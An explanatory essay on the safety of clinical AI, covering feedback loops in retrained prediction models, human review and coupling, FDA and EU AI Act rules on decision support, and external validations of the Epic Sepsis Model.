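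*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) estimated the size of this effect by simulation, using 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. The 2022 preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, gives the details. The team divided the Boston records into ten equal periods and trained a model on one period to predict death. They then simulated its use in the next period by changing a fixed share (from 5% to 75%) of the correctly predicted deaths into survivals, and retrained the model on the altered records. After each retraining, they reset the threshold so that the model still identified 90% of deaths.

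Even when staff prevented only 5% of the correctly predicted deaths, one retraining reduced the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74 and the specificity from 44% to 27%, which raised the number of false alarms from 56 to 73 per 100 patients who would survive. Across its simulations, the published paper reports that one retraining reduced the model's specificity by between 9% and 39% of its original value. The losses levelled off after two or three rounds of retraining. The team tried adding data on which patients had received an intervention, and also tried excluding those patients, but neither fully reversed the losses.

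So few prevented deaths had a surprisingly large effect, and part of the loss may have another cause. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as low risk died because staff trusted the rating and neglected them. To keep catching 90% of deaths, a retrained model may need a threshold low enough to flag some of these patients, which causes many false alarms. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining does damage even with little or no neglect, but their main figures combine the two effects.

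In the simulation, retraining harmed both a simple linear model and a more elaborate one built from many decision trees, and the simple model did worse. A simpler model therefore did not prevent the harmful interaction. Diagnostic models, which identify a condition the patient already has, are immune to this particular loop because later treatment cannot change a past diagnosis. This is another reason to regard the retinal photograph reader as a nearly linear system.

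Later work suggests that the damage depends on how a hospital retrains. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes a study of feedback loops in which models retrained on the full history held up better than models updated only on recent data. In another simulation it covers, retrained sepsis models outperformed unchanged ones after events such as the pandemic, so leaving a model alone is not a general solution. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Girish Nadkarni, a senior researcher on the Vaid study, concludes that hospitals should expect to maintain these models regularly but should not regard them as unreliable.

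### Two models in one hospital

One model can also spoil the data used to train another. In their second scenario, Vaid and colleagues simulated a hospital that uses a model to predict acute kidney injury and later builds a new model to predict death. The training data contained 1,074 deaths, of which 404 had followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. When staff prevented half of the correctly predicted kidney injuries, 185 of those deaths no longer appeared in the data. The data didn't show that these patients had survived because of a warning, so the new model learned that patients with failing kidneys often survive. Its specificity was 54% instead of 63%, although its AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83.

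In the third scenario, both models ran at once. If a doctor acts on a kidney warning by changing a patient's fluids or drugs, the data behind the patient's mortality score are out of date. The simulation treated every such score as invalid. When staff acted on 10% of correct warnings, this invalidated 118 kidney predictions and 141 mortality predictions out of 23,053, compared with 5,841 and 6,962 when they acted on 75%. Acting on seven and a half times as many warnings therefore invalidated about fifty times as many predictions. These figures probably exaggerate the harm, since a small change in treatment need not make another score wrong, but testing each model separately would miss the problem.

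Vaid and colleagues recommend recalculating every score after each change in treatment, but note that continually collecting new data is expensive. They also suggest limiting how many models a hospital applies to one patient.

Patients can affect each other's alerts when a hospital follows up only those with the highest scores. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) examined the effect of adding laboratory results to a model that flagged the top 20% of visits. Among patients who needed admission but had no laboratory results, the share flagged was 72% to 80% lower in all five racial groups than when the model was retrained without the new data. For patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, the share fell from 6.3% to 0.7%.

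The researchers then froze the original model and added only a term for laboratory results. Patients without results stayed in the same order relative to each other, but the system still caught only 7.3% of those who needed admission, because patients with results had moved above them in the ranking. No change to the model closed the gap, but changing how the hospital filled the alert list did. The interaction occurred in the list, so examining the model alone would not have revealed it.

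### What language models add

A risk score has a fixed set of inputs, so people can list what it depends on. A language-model adviser that reads the whole record has no such list, because any sentence in any note, or the wording of the clinician's question, may change its answer.

Some of those sentences may come from other software. Suppose a language model drafts a note about a breathless patient and includes "possible pulmonary embolism" (a clot in the lung). A second model repeats the phrase in a summary. A doctor reads the summary and orders a scan, and the order raises a risk score. The next doctor to open the record finds a note, a summary and a high score that all suggest a clot, and cannot easily tell that all three came from the first model's guess.

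Agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a series of steps, can add further connections. An agent might look up results, run a risk score and, if the hospital allows it, place an order. A clinician used to decide which tool to consult and what to do with the answer, and could notice at either point that something was odd. An agent makes some of those decisions by interacting with other programs.

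*Unsafe at any AUC* argues that treating a large model as a single component only appears to reduce interactions, because the model combines a vast array of components, inputs and human choices. Replacing several tools with one such model may therefore not make things simpler. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which text produced by one generation of models enters the training data of the next and errors can compound. A hospital could create a local version of this loop by training a new model on notes that an older one drafted.

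Vaid and colleagues expect their results to extend to models that use notes and images, because the recorded outcomes are distorted whatever inputs a model uses. But they simulated only models that use tables of data, and neither they nor Kolt and colleagues measured such a loop in a working hospital. An editorial published with the Vaid study predicted that language models would make it increasingly hard to monitor models and work out why they fail, as quoted in ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). A language model might also help, for instance by tracing each statement in a record to its first appearance.

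### Why good accuracy figures are not enough

These interactions help explain the central argument of *Unsafe at any AUC*, by Joshua Kroll and colleagues. Engineers test a component by checking whether it meets its specification and whether the specification was right. Benchmark performance, robustness and measured bias are all properties of a component. Kroll and colleagues consider evaluating these properties necessary for responsible design but insufficient for safety, because accidents can happen even when every component works as specified.

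One example is a model that allocated extra care to high-risk patients in the US. It used the cost of patients' past care as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients spend less on care than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. A test of how well it predicted costs would not have revealed this.

Most of the paper's evidence comes from disasters in other industries. These cases can show that sound components may form an unsafe system, but not how often this happens. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) provides firmer support, with a mathematical proof that even a model with a single yes-or-no input can harm patients while its AUC stays the same or rises.

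In their example, a cancer centre wants to give less radiotherapy to dying patients because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The invented figures below show the effect for 100 patients of each type, assuming that radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing tumours.

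| Policy | Survivors, fast-growing | Survivors, slow-growing | Total survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Treat everyone** | 40 | 60 | 100 | 0.60 |
| **Treat only slow-growing tumours** | 20 | 60 | 80 | 0.71 |

The model looks more accurate after twenty more patients die, because the two groups now differ more. The opposite can happen when staff give an effective treatment to the highest-risk patients. The deaths the model predicted do not occur, so its AUC falls. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might keep the harmful model and withdraw the useful one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that hospitals should judge a model by its effect on treatment decisions and patients' outcomes.

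### Are these just component failures?

A sceptic could still object that the failures hospitals actually find are much more ordinary. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One involved a rule that reminded doctors to check thyroid function in patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for at least a year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so the reminders declined gradually instead of stopping. A researcher discovered the fault by chance during a demonstration in February 2013. By then the system had failed to issue an estimated 9,774 reminders.

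The other three malfunctions also had ordinary causes. Someone, apparently by accident, added conditions about sex and smoking to a rule for lead tests in two-year-olds, which stopped its alerts for 850 days. A software upgrade generated about 860,000 surplus alerts, including many in the record of a healthy two-month-old boy, some of them reminders for mammograms. A fault in an outside drug database led the system to recommend aspirin and similar drugs for patients who were already taking them. When the researchers surveyed hospital informatics chiefs, 27 of the 29 who replied had seen at least one malfunction, though the sample was not representative. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases, many of them due to errors in the lists of ways to give a drug.

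These are component failures by Perrow's definition, because in each case something specific broke and investigators could trace the consequences once they found the fault. The sceptic is therefore right about most of the known failures, and better testing and maintenance would prevent many of them.

A survey of malfunctions is a poor way to find system accidents, because people report a malfunction when they can point to something that went wrong. When a successful model distorts its own training data, there is no such fault to report. The distinction between component and system accidents is also unclear. Perrow counts Chernobyl as a component accident, whereas *Unsafe at any AUC* cites it as a disaster in which investigators found no specific component failure. Still, the evidence for the more elaborate interactions comes largely from simulations and mathematics, and none of these studies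 traces an injury to such an interaction.

Interactive complexity can also affect how long a simple fault stays hidden. The amiodarone rule depended on a code that people maintained in another part of the system, and old codes in existing records made the failure harder to notice. Staff reported the surplus alerts almost immediately, but the lead rule produced no alerts for more than two years, and the amiodarone fault lasted more than three.

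## How can a tool's error be stopped before it harms a patient?

A faulty rule or a distorted model can harm a patient only if its wrong output changes how someone treats that patient. People who call clinical decision support loosely coupled can accept that the software is complex and will keep making mistakes. They argue that a mistake has to pass through other people, and usually takes some time, before it affects the patient.

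Unforeseen interactions matter much less when people can correct the result without finding the cause. If a patient is not improving on a drug that a program recommended, the doctor can change the drug, whether the program went wrong because of an outdated code, a feedback loop or something nobody ever works out. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the operators needed to understand what was happening inside the plant before they could stop it, and they could not understand it. Before they had this software, hospitals developed second opinions, pharmacy checks and follow-up visits to catch doctors' own mistakes, and these checks can also catch a program's bad advice.

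Bianchi and colleagues ask whether anyone would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly only 80% of the time. They suggest that a reasonable answer would depend on the consequences of a failure. On the loose-coupling view, when a failure occurs in medicine, somebody usually notices and corrects it.

### One wrong recommendation, step by step

Suppose a woman goes to a clinic with a bladder infection, and a program recommends an antibiotic based on her symptoms, recent hospital stays and past prescriptions. The bacterium is resistant to that drug. A hospital elsewhere discovered this last year, but the program cannot read that hospital's records.

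The first protection is clinician review. The doctor asks about earlier infections, and the woman remembers that the same tablets did nothing last time. Review works here because the patient supplies information the program lacked. A doctor who only reread the record would see the same incomplete data and would probably accept the program's recommendation.

Even if the doctor doesn't suspect an error, the decision can still wait. For a mild infection, the doctor may be able to offer pain relief and hold off on antibiotics for a day or two. This gives the laboratory time to grow bacteria from a urine sample and test several drugs on them. Because the result does not depend on the program's data, it can expose a mistake that a careful reading of the record would miss.

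Suppose the doctor has already prescribed the wrong drug when the result arrives. The doctor can switch to another, because the pharmacy stocks several antibiotics. If nobody sent a sample, follow-up can still catch the error. After three days the woman phones to say she is no better, and the doctor stops the first drug and prescribes a different one. The switch ends the error but doesn't fully undo it, because she has had three more days of pain and some risk of the infection reaching her kidneys.

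The protections are weaker if the same program makes the same mistake about a patient with sepsis.

| Step | Protection | Bladder infection in a clinic | Sepsis on a ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Review** | A check before anyone acts | The doctor can question the patient | The patient may be too ill to answer |
| **Decision** | Delay | A day or two | Very little |
| **Decision** | A second test | The result can guide the choice of drug | The result comes after the first doses |
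| **Treatment** | Another treatment | Several other antibiotics | Other antibiotics, if staff switch soon enough |
| **Follow-up** | Reversal | A new drug usually clears the infection | A new drug may come too late to prevent organ damage |

Doctors partly make up for the lack of time by starting sepsis treatment with antibiotics that kill a wide range of bacteria. Somebody had to plan this buffer in advance, as Perrow expects in a tightly coupled system.

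Researchers have studied clinician review much more than later steps such as second tests. *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence* (Challen, 2019) describes preliminary results from a large study of the Apple Watch, which can alert its wearer to possible atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Follow-up recordings from a patch worn on the chest confirmed only 34% of the alerts. Atrial fibrillation can come and go, so some of the unconfirmed alerts may have been correct, and the number of alerts was small. Still, a doctor who took every alert as a diagnosis would probably have treated many healthy people.

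The second test also takes an appointment, equipment and someone to read the result. Challen quotes a concern that widespread use of the watch by young people at low risk will lead to unnecessary medical evaluations. A tool that produces many false alarms can therefore use up the slack that makes its errors harmless.

All these protections work best when there is an output to question. When a program misses a sick patient, there is no recommendation to review and no order to delay, and extra time may only let the disease progress. The patient is no worse off than in a hospital without the program only if staff keep looking as carefully as they did before. The FDA warns of errors of omission, in which clinicians fail to act because the software did not prompt them.

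The quality of review may also decline over the years. Challen observes that people generally expect a clinician to step in when a program makes a mistake, although studies have found that wrong advice sways clinicians. He reports only limited evidence that decision support makes people lose skills they already have. He is more worried that those who train with it never learn to work without it, but the study he cites for this is about drivers and automated cars. If he is right about medicine, a hospital's review step could catch fewer errors with each new group of staff, even if the official procedure stayed the same.

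### What a confirmation step can do

Bianchi and colleagues grouped the AI of their day with universities as complex but loosely coupled systems, because few AI systems fed one model's output into another. That is coupling between programs, but the argument about clinicians concerns coupling between a program and a patient. A single model directly controlling a drug pump would be loosely coupled in their sense, even though it would be tightly coupled to the patient.

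They expected the coupling between programs to tighten, and gave the example of a language model connected to the brakes and steering of a self-driving car. Their remedy was a screen where the user confirms each operation. The medical equivalent is an order that a program prepares and a doctor must sign before it takes effect. This step allows the process to wait, which is one of Perrow's marks of loose coupling.

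Developers now commonly connect a language model to other programs and let it act on the results, so the observation that few systems join models together no longer holds. The change has also reached medical products. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, mentions chatbots for clinicians and AI-generated prescription renewals and referral letters among the newer products that the FDA has yet to address directly. With an older tool, a doctor read a suggestion and then wrote the prescription, but when a program drafts the renewal, the doctor may do no more than sign it.

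Speed also matters. Bianchi and colleagues point out that if a model and a person have the same error rate, the faster one makes more errors in a given time. Suppose a doctor who used to spend six minutes on each renewal now signs 60 drafts an hour. The doctor still confirms each one, but has only a minute to do it. If one in 50 is wrong at either speed, the doctor now has to find about six errors in five hours instead of one.

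Some writers reject the view that AI is loosely coupled. *Be Like Pixar, Not NASA*, an essay in *Reason* magazine, places AI systems beside nuclear plants on Perrow's chart. It quotes John Sviokla, a specialist in information systems, who argues that a system whose workings nobody can inspect is "de facto tightly coupled", because the user can only accept or reject its output.

Sviokla's argument conflates opacity and coupling. A doctor who cannot see how a program chose an antibiotic can still wait, send a urine sample or change the drug. Being free to reject the program's output is also a form of loose coupling, because the work can continue without that output. But opacity does weaken clinician review. A doctor who can see that the program used no records from other hospitals knows what to ask the patient, while one who sees only the name of a drug has to guess where the recommendation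 might be wrong.

### How much the protections add up to

A simple formula combines the steps:

**Expected harm = errors × chance that review misses an error × chance that nobody reverses it in time**

The last term covers everything after review, including delay, second tests and other treatments. Suppose a ward's software makes 100 errors in a year. If clinicians catch 70% of them and staff reverse 80% of the rest before they do harm, 6 patients are harmed (100 × 0.3 × 0.2). The main attraction of the loose-coupling argument is that two mediocre protections can together stop 94% of the errors, as they do here.

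The calculation assumes that the ward's performance on each task stays the same all year. In the table, the ward is instead calm 80% of the time and saturated the other 20%, and errors occur at a steady rate. The figures for each state are invented.

| State of the ward | Errors | Caught in review | Missed | Share of missed errors reversed | Patients harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Calm** | 80 | 82.5% | 14 | 95% | 0.7 |
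| **Saturated** | 20 | 20% | 16 | 20% | 12.8 |
| **Whole year** | 100 | 70% | 30 | 55% | 13.5 |

Averaged over time, the ward still catches 70% of errors (0.8 × 82.5% + 0.2 × 20%) and has an 80% chance of reversing one that gets through (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20%). Yet the number of patients harmed has more than doubled, from 6 to 13.5, because most of the missed errors occur when the ward is saturated and staff are least able to reverse them. Staff therefore reverse only 55% of the errors that review misses.

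The formula gives the right answer, 100 × 0.3 × 0.45 = 13.5, if its last term is the chance of failing to reverse an error that review has missed. Multiplying two averages taken separately gives the wrong answer here because it omits the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. Here the product of the averages is 0.06 and the covariance is 0.075, which gives 100 × (0.06 + 0.075) = 13.5.

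The additional 7.5 patients come to harm because one shortage of staff and beds disables both safeguards together, which is a common-mode failure. Variation in review alone does not cause the extra harm. If review varied as in the table but staff always reversed 80% of missed errors, 2.8 patients would be harmed in calm periods and 3.2 in saturated ones, which is again a total of 6.

The example also suggests that a hospital should focus on saturated periods. Perfect review during calm periods would spare only 0.7 patients a year, while raising the catch rate in saturated periods from 20% to 50% would spare 4.8. The share of time that the ward is saturated matters even more. If it were saturated for 40% of the year, with the same rates in each state, about 26 patients would come to harm. Many English hospitals run at about 95% occupancy through the winter, so 40% may be plausible for some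 wards.

Real wards would differ from this model. A full ward has more patients and so probably more software errors, which would make the result worse, but many wrong outputs would do no harm even if nobody corrected them. The formula also counts all injuries equally. Challen describes a program that classified skin conditions in artificial test cases more accurately than clinicians did, but missed more of the malignant ones. The program would do better than the clinicians on a count of errors, but might not if the errors were weighted by their consequences.

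### The right to review in US law

American law on decision support uses some of the same tests. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted certain software from regulation as a medical device. The text of the statute, available from the government's govinfo service, sets four conditions, which can be paraphrased as follows:

- The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitoring equipment.
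- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

Hospitals can still use software that fails a condition, but its maker may have to meet FDA requirements, such as getting clearance before selling it. The last condition in effect lets clinician review replace FDA review.

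Congress also allowed the government to withdraw the exemption from a particular software function that is reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health. Officials must first consider how likely and how severe the harm would be if the function failed, how much it is meant to support clinical judgement, and who will use it and where. They must also consider whether a professional has a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis of its advice. These factors are close to the terms in the harm formula, although none expressly covers whether somebody could reverse the error afterwards.

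Whether the law treats a program as a device depends on more than coupling. A program that reads scans is a device even if a radiologist has a week to check its findings, because it analyses images.

The FDA interprets the conditions in guidance that is not legally binding. Software for urgent decisions, such as the 24-hour heart prediction described earlier, fails the review condition because there is too little time for review. The FDA applies the same test to other pairs of similar programs. It does not intend to enforce its device requirements for a program that recommends either conservative care or a surgical referral for chronic low back pain. It still oversees a program that does the same for acute back pain after an injury, because the patient may need immediate treatment. The agency also distinguishes a program that estimates the risk of death in the year after a lung transplant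 from one that uses near real-time measurements to predict death during an operation.

To catch a tool's error, a clinician needs enough information to check its advice, as well as time. Another of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The clinician has the time and training to assess its advice, but has not been adequately told which information the program uses, how the maker tested the model, or what most influenced the recommendation. The FDA regards this program as a device because the clinician cannot review the basis for its advice. The agency recommends that makers describe the inputs, method and testing in plain language, and show when a patient's data are missing or unexpected. It also advises them to put the most important details first, since a long technical document could make the advice harder to review.

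### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software* transcribes the previous version, so readers can compare the two.

| Software | 2022 guidance | Guidance now in force |
|---|---|---|
| **For a time-critical decision** | Fails both the recommendation and review conditions | Fails the review condition |
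| **Giving a single recommendation** | Fails the recommendation condition | Still fails it, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| **Giving a risk score** | Fails the recommendation condition | The FDA applies the same policy where a single score is clinically appropriate |
| **Sounding an alarm for a life-threatening condition** | A device | A device |

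In its 2022 guidance, the FDA warned about automation bias, the tendency to accept software output without enough independent checking. It thought clinicians were more prone to this bias when the software gave a single answer rather than a list, and that urgency left them too little time to consider other information. The current version drops the discussion of single answers but keeps the point about urgency. In Perrow's terms, the agency has become less strict about whether the software shows clinicians an alternative, but it still insists that they have enough time.

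The change has a considerable practical effect on risk scores, which are among the most common products of machine learning in medicine. A maker of a score for slow decisions can now expect the FDA not to regulate it if it meets the other conditions. Little has changed for urgent decisions, because the 2022 guidance already included the time test in the review condition. The FDA has only removed a duplicate, although Covington describes the test as an addition to that condition.

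The time test rests on little evidence. The FDA cites one 2004 conference paper, published by an aeronautics institute, for its statement that automation bias increases in urgent situations. The reasoning is plausible without the paper, since people need time to check a recommendation, but it does not establish how many minutes are enough.

Covington notes that the FDA has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. Officials offered some hints at a public meeting in March, transcribed as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). They said that a prediction about the next 24 hours does not automatically fail the review condition, although their own example of a program predicting cardiovascular events within that period does fail. They also said that using software in acute or intensive care does not by itself make it a device, and that software built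 on a language model can qualify for the exemption if it gives clinicians enough information to review its recommendations independently.

The FDA sensibly sets no limit in hours, because 24 hours may be ample for changing a diet and far too long for treating a stroke. This leaves makers to judge how much time their users will have. The FDA assesses a program on its intended use, by a clinician whom the maker expects to have enough time and training. A program that meets that description in a calm clinic can also be used in a hospital where the clinician is covering for two absent colleagues. The exemption depends on whether the software makes review possible, and the maker does not have to show what share of errors reviewers catch.

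### Human oversight in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, whereas US law treats the possibility of clinician review as a reason to exempt software. Under Article 14 of the Act, makers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system. However, a person who can cancel a program's order cannot necessarily undo a treatment that has begun.

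Article 26 extends responsibility to hospitals and other organisations that use high-risk systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. A hospital that gives its reviewers no time could hardly claim to support them, so the Article addresses a weakness that the American exemption largely leaves to hospitals. But the Act sets no minimum review time or required rate of catching errors, so its effect will depend largely on how regulators interpret "support".

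Most AI-based medical devices will fall under these duties. The law firm Taylor Wessing says in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* that only a narrow group may fall outside the high-risk class, such as certain low-risk devices that their makers may certify themselves. Industry associations had asked for AI requirements to apply to medical devices only through the existing device laws, and the European Parliament had proposed a similar change, but the final compromise left it out. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify medical devices in Europe, confirms in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that the AI Act's requirements still apply directly.

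The duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them for high-risk systems. For AI in medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For uses the Act lists separately as high-risk, including the triage of emergency patients, it moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, European hospitals can buy and use such software under the existing rules for medical devices.

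## What does the record of the Epic Sepsis Model show?

American and European law both rely on clinicians to catch a tool's errors, but neither requires proof of how many they catch. The record of the Epic Sepsis Model provides some evidence for one disease. The model is an alarm built into the electronic health record that Epic Systems sells to hospitals. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) calls it perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care. Several teams outside the company have compared its scores with patients' outcomes.

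### From a score to an alert

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the US, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). Doctors treat it with antibiotics and often with intravenous fluids, and the sooner they start the better. Dutta and colleagues cite research that links each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. If that increase is relative and compounds, a group with 10 deaths per 100 patients under immediate treatment would have 10.4 after an hour's delay and 12.7 after six hours. An hour's delay therefore seldom determines whether an average patient survives, but no delay is known to be safe, and patients whose blood pressure has already collapsed probably have less time.

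Yasir Tarabichi, a lung specialist who tested the model at the MetroHealth hospital system in Cleveland, warned in a 2021 talk, *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration*, that rushing emergency doctors raises the risk of wrong diagnoses and unnecessary antibiotics. Sepsis is easy to confuse with other conditions in its early hours. Karandeep Singh, who studied the model at Michigan, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors often can't be certain about sepsis until afterwards.

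Epic released version 1 of the model in 2018. It is a regression that combines vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses, drug orders and other parts of the record into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score about every 15 minutes for every adult in the hospital. Epic suggested that hospitals set the alert threshold between 5 and 8. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied two Houston emergency departments in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. The alert there is a pop-up that interrupts a doctor or nurse only when they open the chart of a patient with a score of 6 or more.

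A patient who stays for a day receives 96 scores, one every 15 minutes, and each could trigger a false alarm. If a patient without sepsis had a 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold at each calculation, and the calculations were independent, about 9% of such patients would trigger an alert within a day and 32% within four days. Real scores are not independent, because a patient's pulse and blood count usually change little in 15 minutes, so the share would grow more slowly. Even so, a model that is nearly always right about the next few hours can flag a large share of patients over a whole stay.

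### The 2021 validation

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of version 1, a test on patients whose data had not been used to build the model. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a patient as septic if the record met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or contained a sepsis diagnosis code along with signs of inflammation and organ damage. The results below are for an alert threshold of 6. Cells the study did not report are calculated by subtraction from its published totals.

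| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Score reached 6** | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| **Score stayed below 6** | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| **Total** | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

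Many accounts of the study treated the AUC as the share of patients whom the model classified correctly. HealthITAnalytics wrote that it correctly identified patients at risk "just 63 percent of the time", and the University of Michigan's own announcement used similar words. But the AUC is the share of pairs, each with one patient who had sepsis and one who did not, in which the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score. The share of patients classified correctly depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 6 it was 80% ((843 + 29,775) ÷ 38,455), but this means little because a model that never raised an alert would have been right for about 93% of hospitalisations.

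Another widely quoted figure, 7%, is also easy to misread. Of all 2,552 sepsis cases, 183 (7%) were flagged by the model and had not received timely antibiotics from clinicians. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* explains timely as before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reported instead that the model identified only 7% of the septic patients whom clinicians had missed. That share would be higher than 7%, because its denominator would be the number of septic patients treated late, which is smaller than 2,552.

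Of the model's 843 correct alerts, 183 (22%) were for septic patients who did not get antibiotics in time. Clinicians treated the other 660 in time anyway. Altogether, the model flagged 38 hospitalisations for each of those 183 patients.

### Epic's reply, and the dispute over what counts as sepsis

Epic told Jercich that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up, without the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. It said that a threshold of 6 was suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while doctors and nurses on the ward should have a higher one, to reduce false alarms. The company also said that customers had "complete transparency" into the model. It added that the model would probably have identified the 183 patients, whom staff might otherwise have missed.

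Tuning the threshold might have reduced the number of false alarms, but it would not have changed the AUC, which covers every threshold. With a higher threshold, the model would also have missed at least as many cases, and it was already missing two-thirds of them. EHRIntelligence describes another study of version 1 in which higher thresholds reduced false alarms but led to too many missed cases and later detection.

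Epic's point about the 183 patients is stronger. If assessing each flagged patient took five minutes, staff would spend a little over three hours (38 × 5 = 190 minutes) to find one whose treatment was late. A hospital might reasonably accept that for such a dangerous disease. The calculation assumes that staff would assess the thirty-eighth patient as carefully as the first, and that the alert would come early enough to speed up treatment. The 2021 study did not test either assumption.

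Much of the gap between the two sets of accuracy figures comes from different definitions of sepsis and its onset. Epic built version 1 from about 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems. Singh objected that the company identified sepsis partly from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way predicts when clinicians will recognise sepsis. Singh did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis, and said that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. The difference matters for safety because a hospital wants an alarm mainly for patients whose sepsis clinicians have not yet recognised.

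### An alarm that follows the doctor

Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor's order could raise the score and trigger an alert about a patient already receiving treatment. If the patient had sepsis, the alert would still count as a correct prediction.

Kamran and colleagues, a Michigan team that included Singh, measured how much of the model's apparent accuracy came from such scores. For 77,582 hospitalisations, of which 3,766 involved sepsis, they identified the time of the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that can show organs are short of oxygen). In 85% of the sepsis cases, one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. The team then calculated accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

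| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All, until discharge** | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| **Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria** | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| **Only those before the first order as well** | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The Epic Sepsis Model did no better than chance before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) attributes this to data that may enter the record too late to help.

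Only part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47 comes from copying. Earlier scores also use less information, and predicting further ahead is harder. To separate these causes, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUC fell by 0.15 and the comparison model's by 0.09, so perhaps two-fifths of the Epic model's drop comes from its use of orders. The method may also have understated both models' performance, because it used each patient's highest score before the cut-off. A septic patient might have only a few hours of scores before the first order, while a patient without sepsis typically stayed for several days and had more chances of a high score.

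Other hospitals also found that the alert often came too late. At the two Houston departments, Ostermayer and colleagues examined 145,885 visits in 2023. Within a six-hour window, the alert had a sensitivity of 14.7% and a positive predictive value of 7.6%. The median warning time was zero minutes, because about half the alerts for septic patients appeared only after sepsis had begun. The Hospitalist reports a much smaller study in which clinicians typically ordered antibiotics slightly before the alert appeared.

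### Version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Epic trained it using the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes. Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection and a measurable decline in organ function. The model's inputs still include medication records.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far, covering 227,091 hospital encounters, including emergency visits, in four health systems that had retrained the model locally. Its first author, Wong, also led the 2021 study, and its last author was Tarabichi. To compare the sites fairly, the team set each one's threshold so that the model identified 60% of sepsis cases.

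| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AUC** | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
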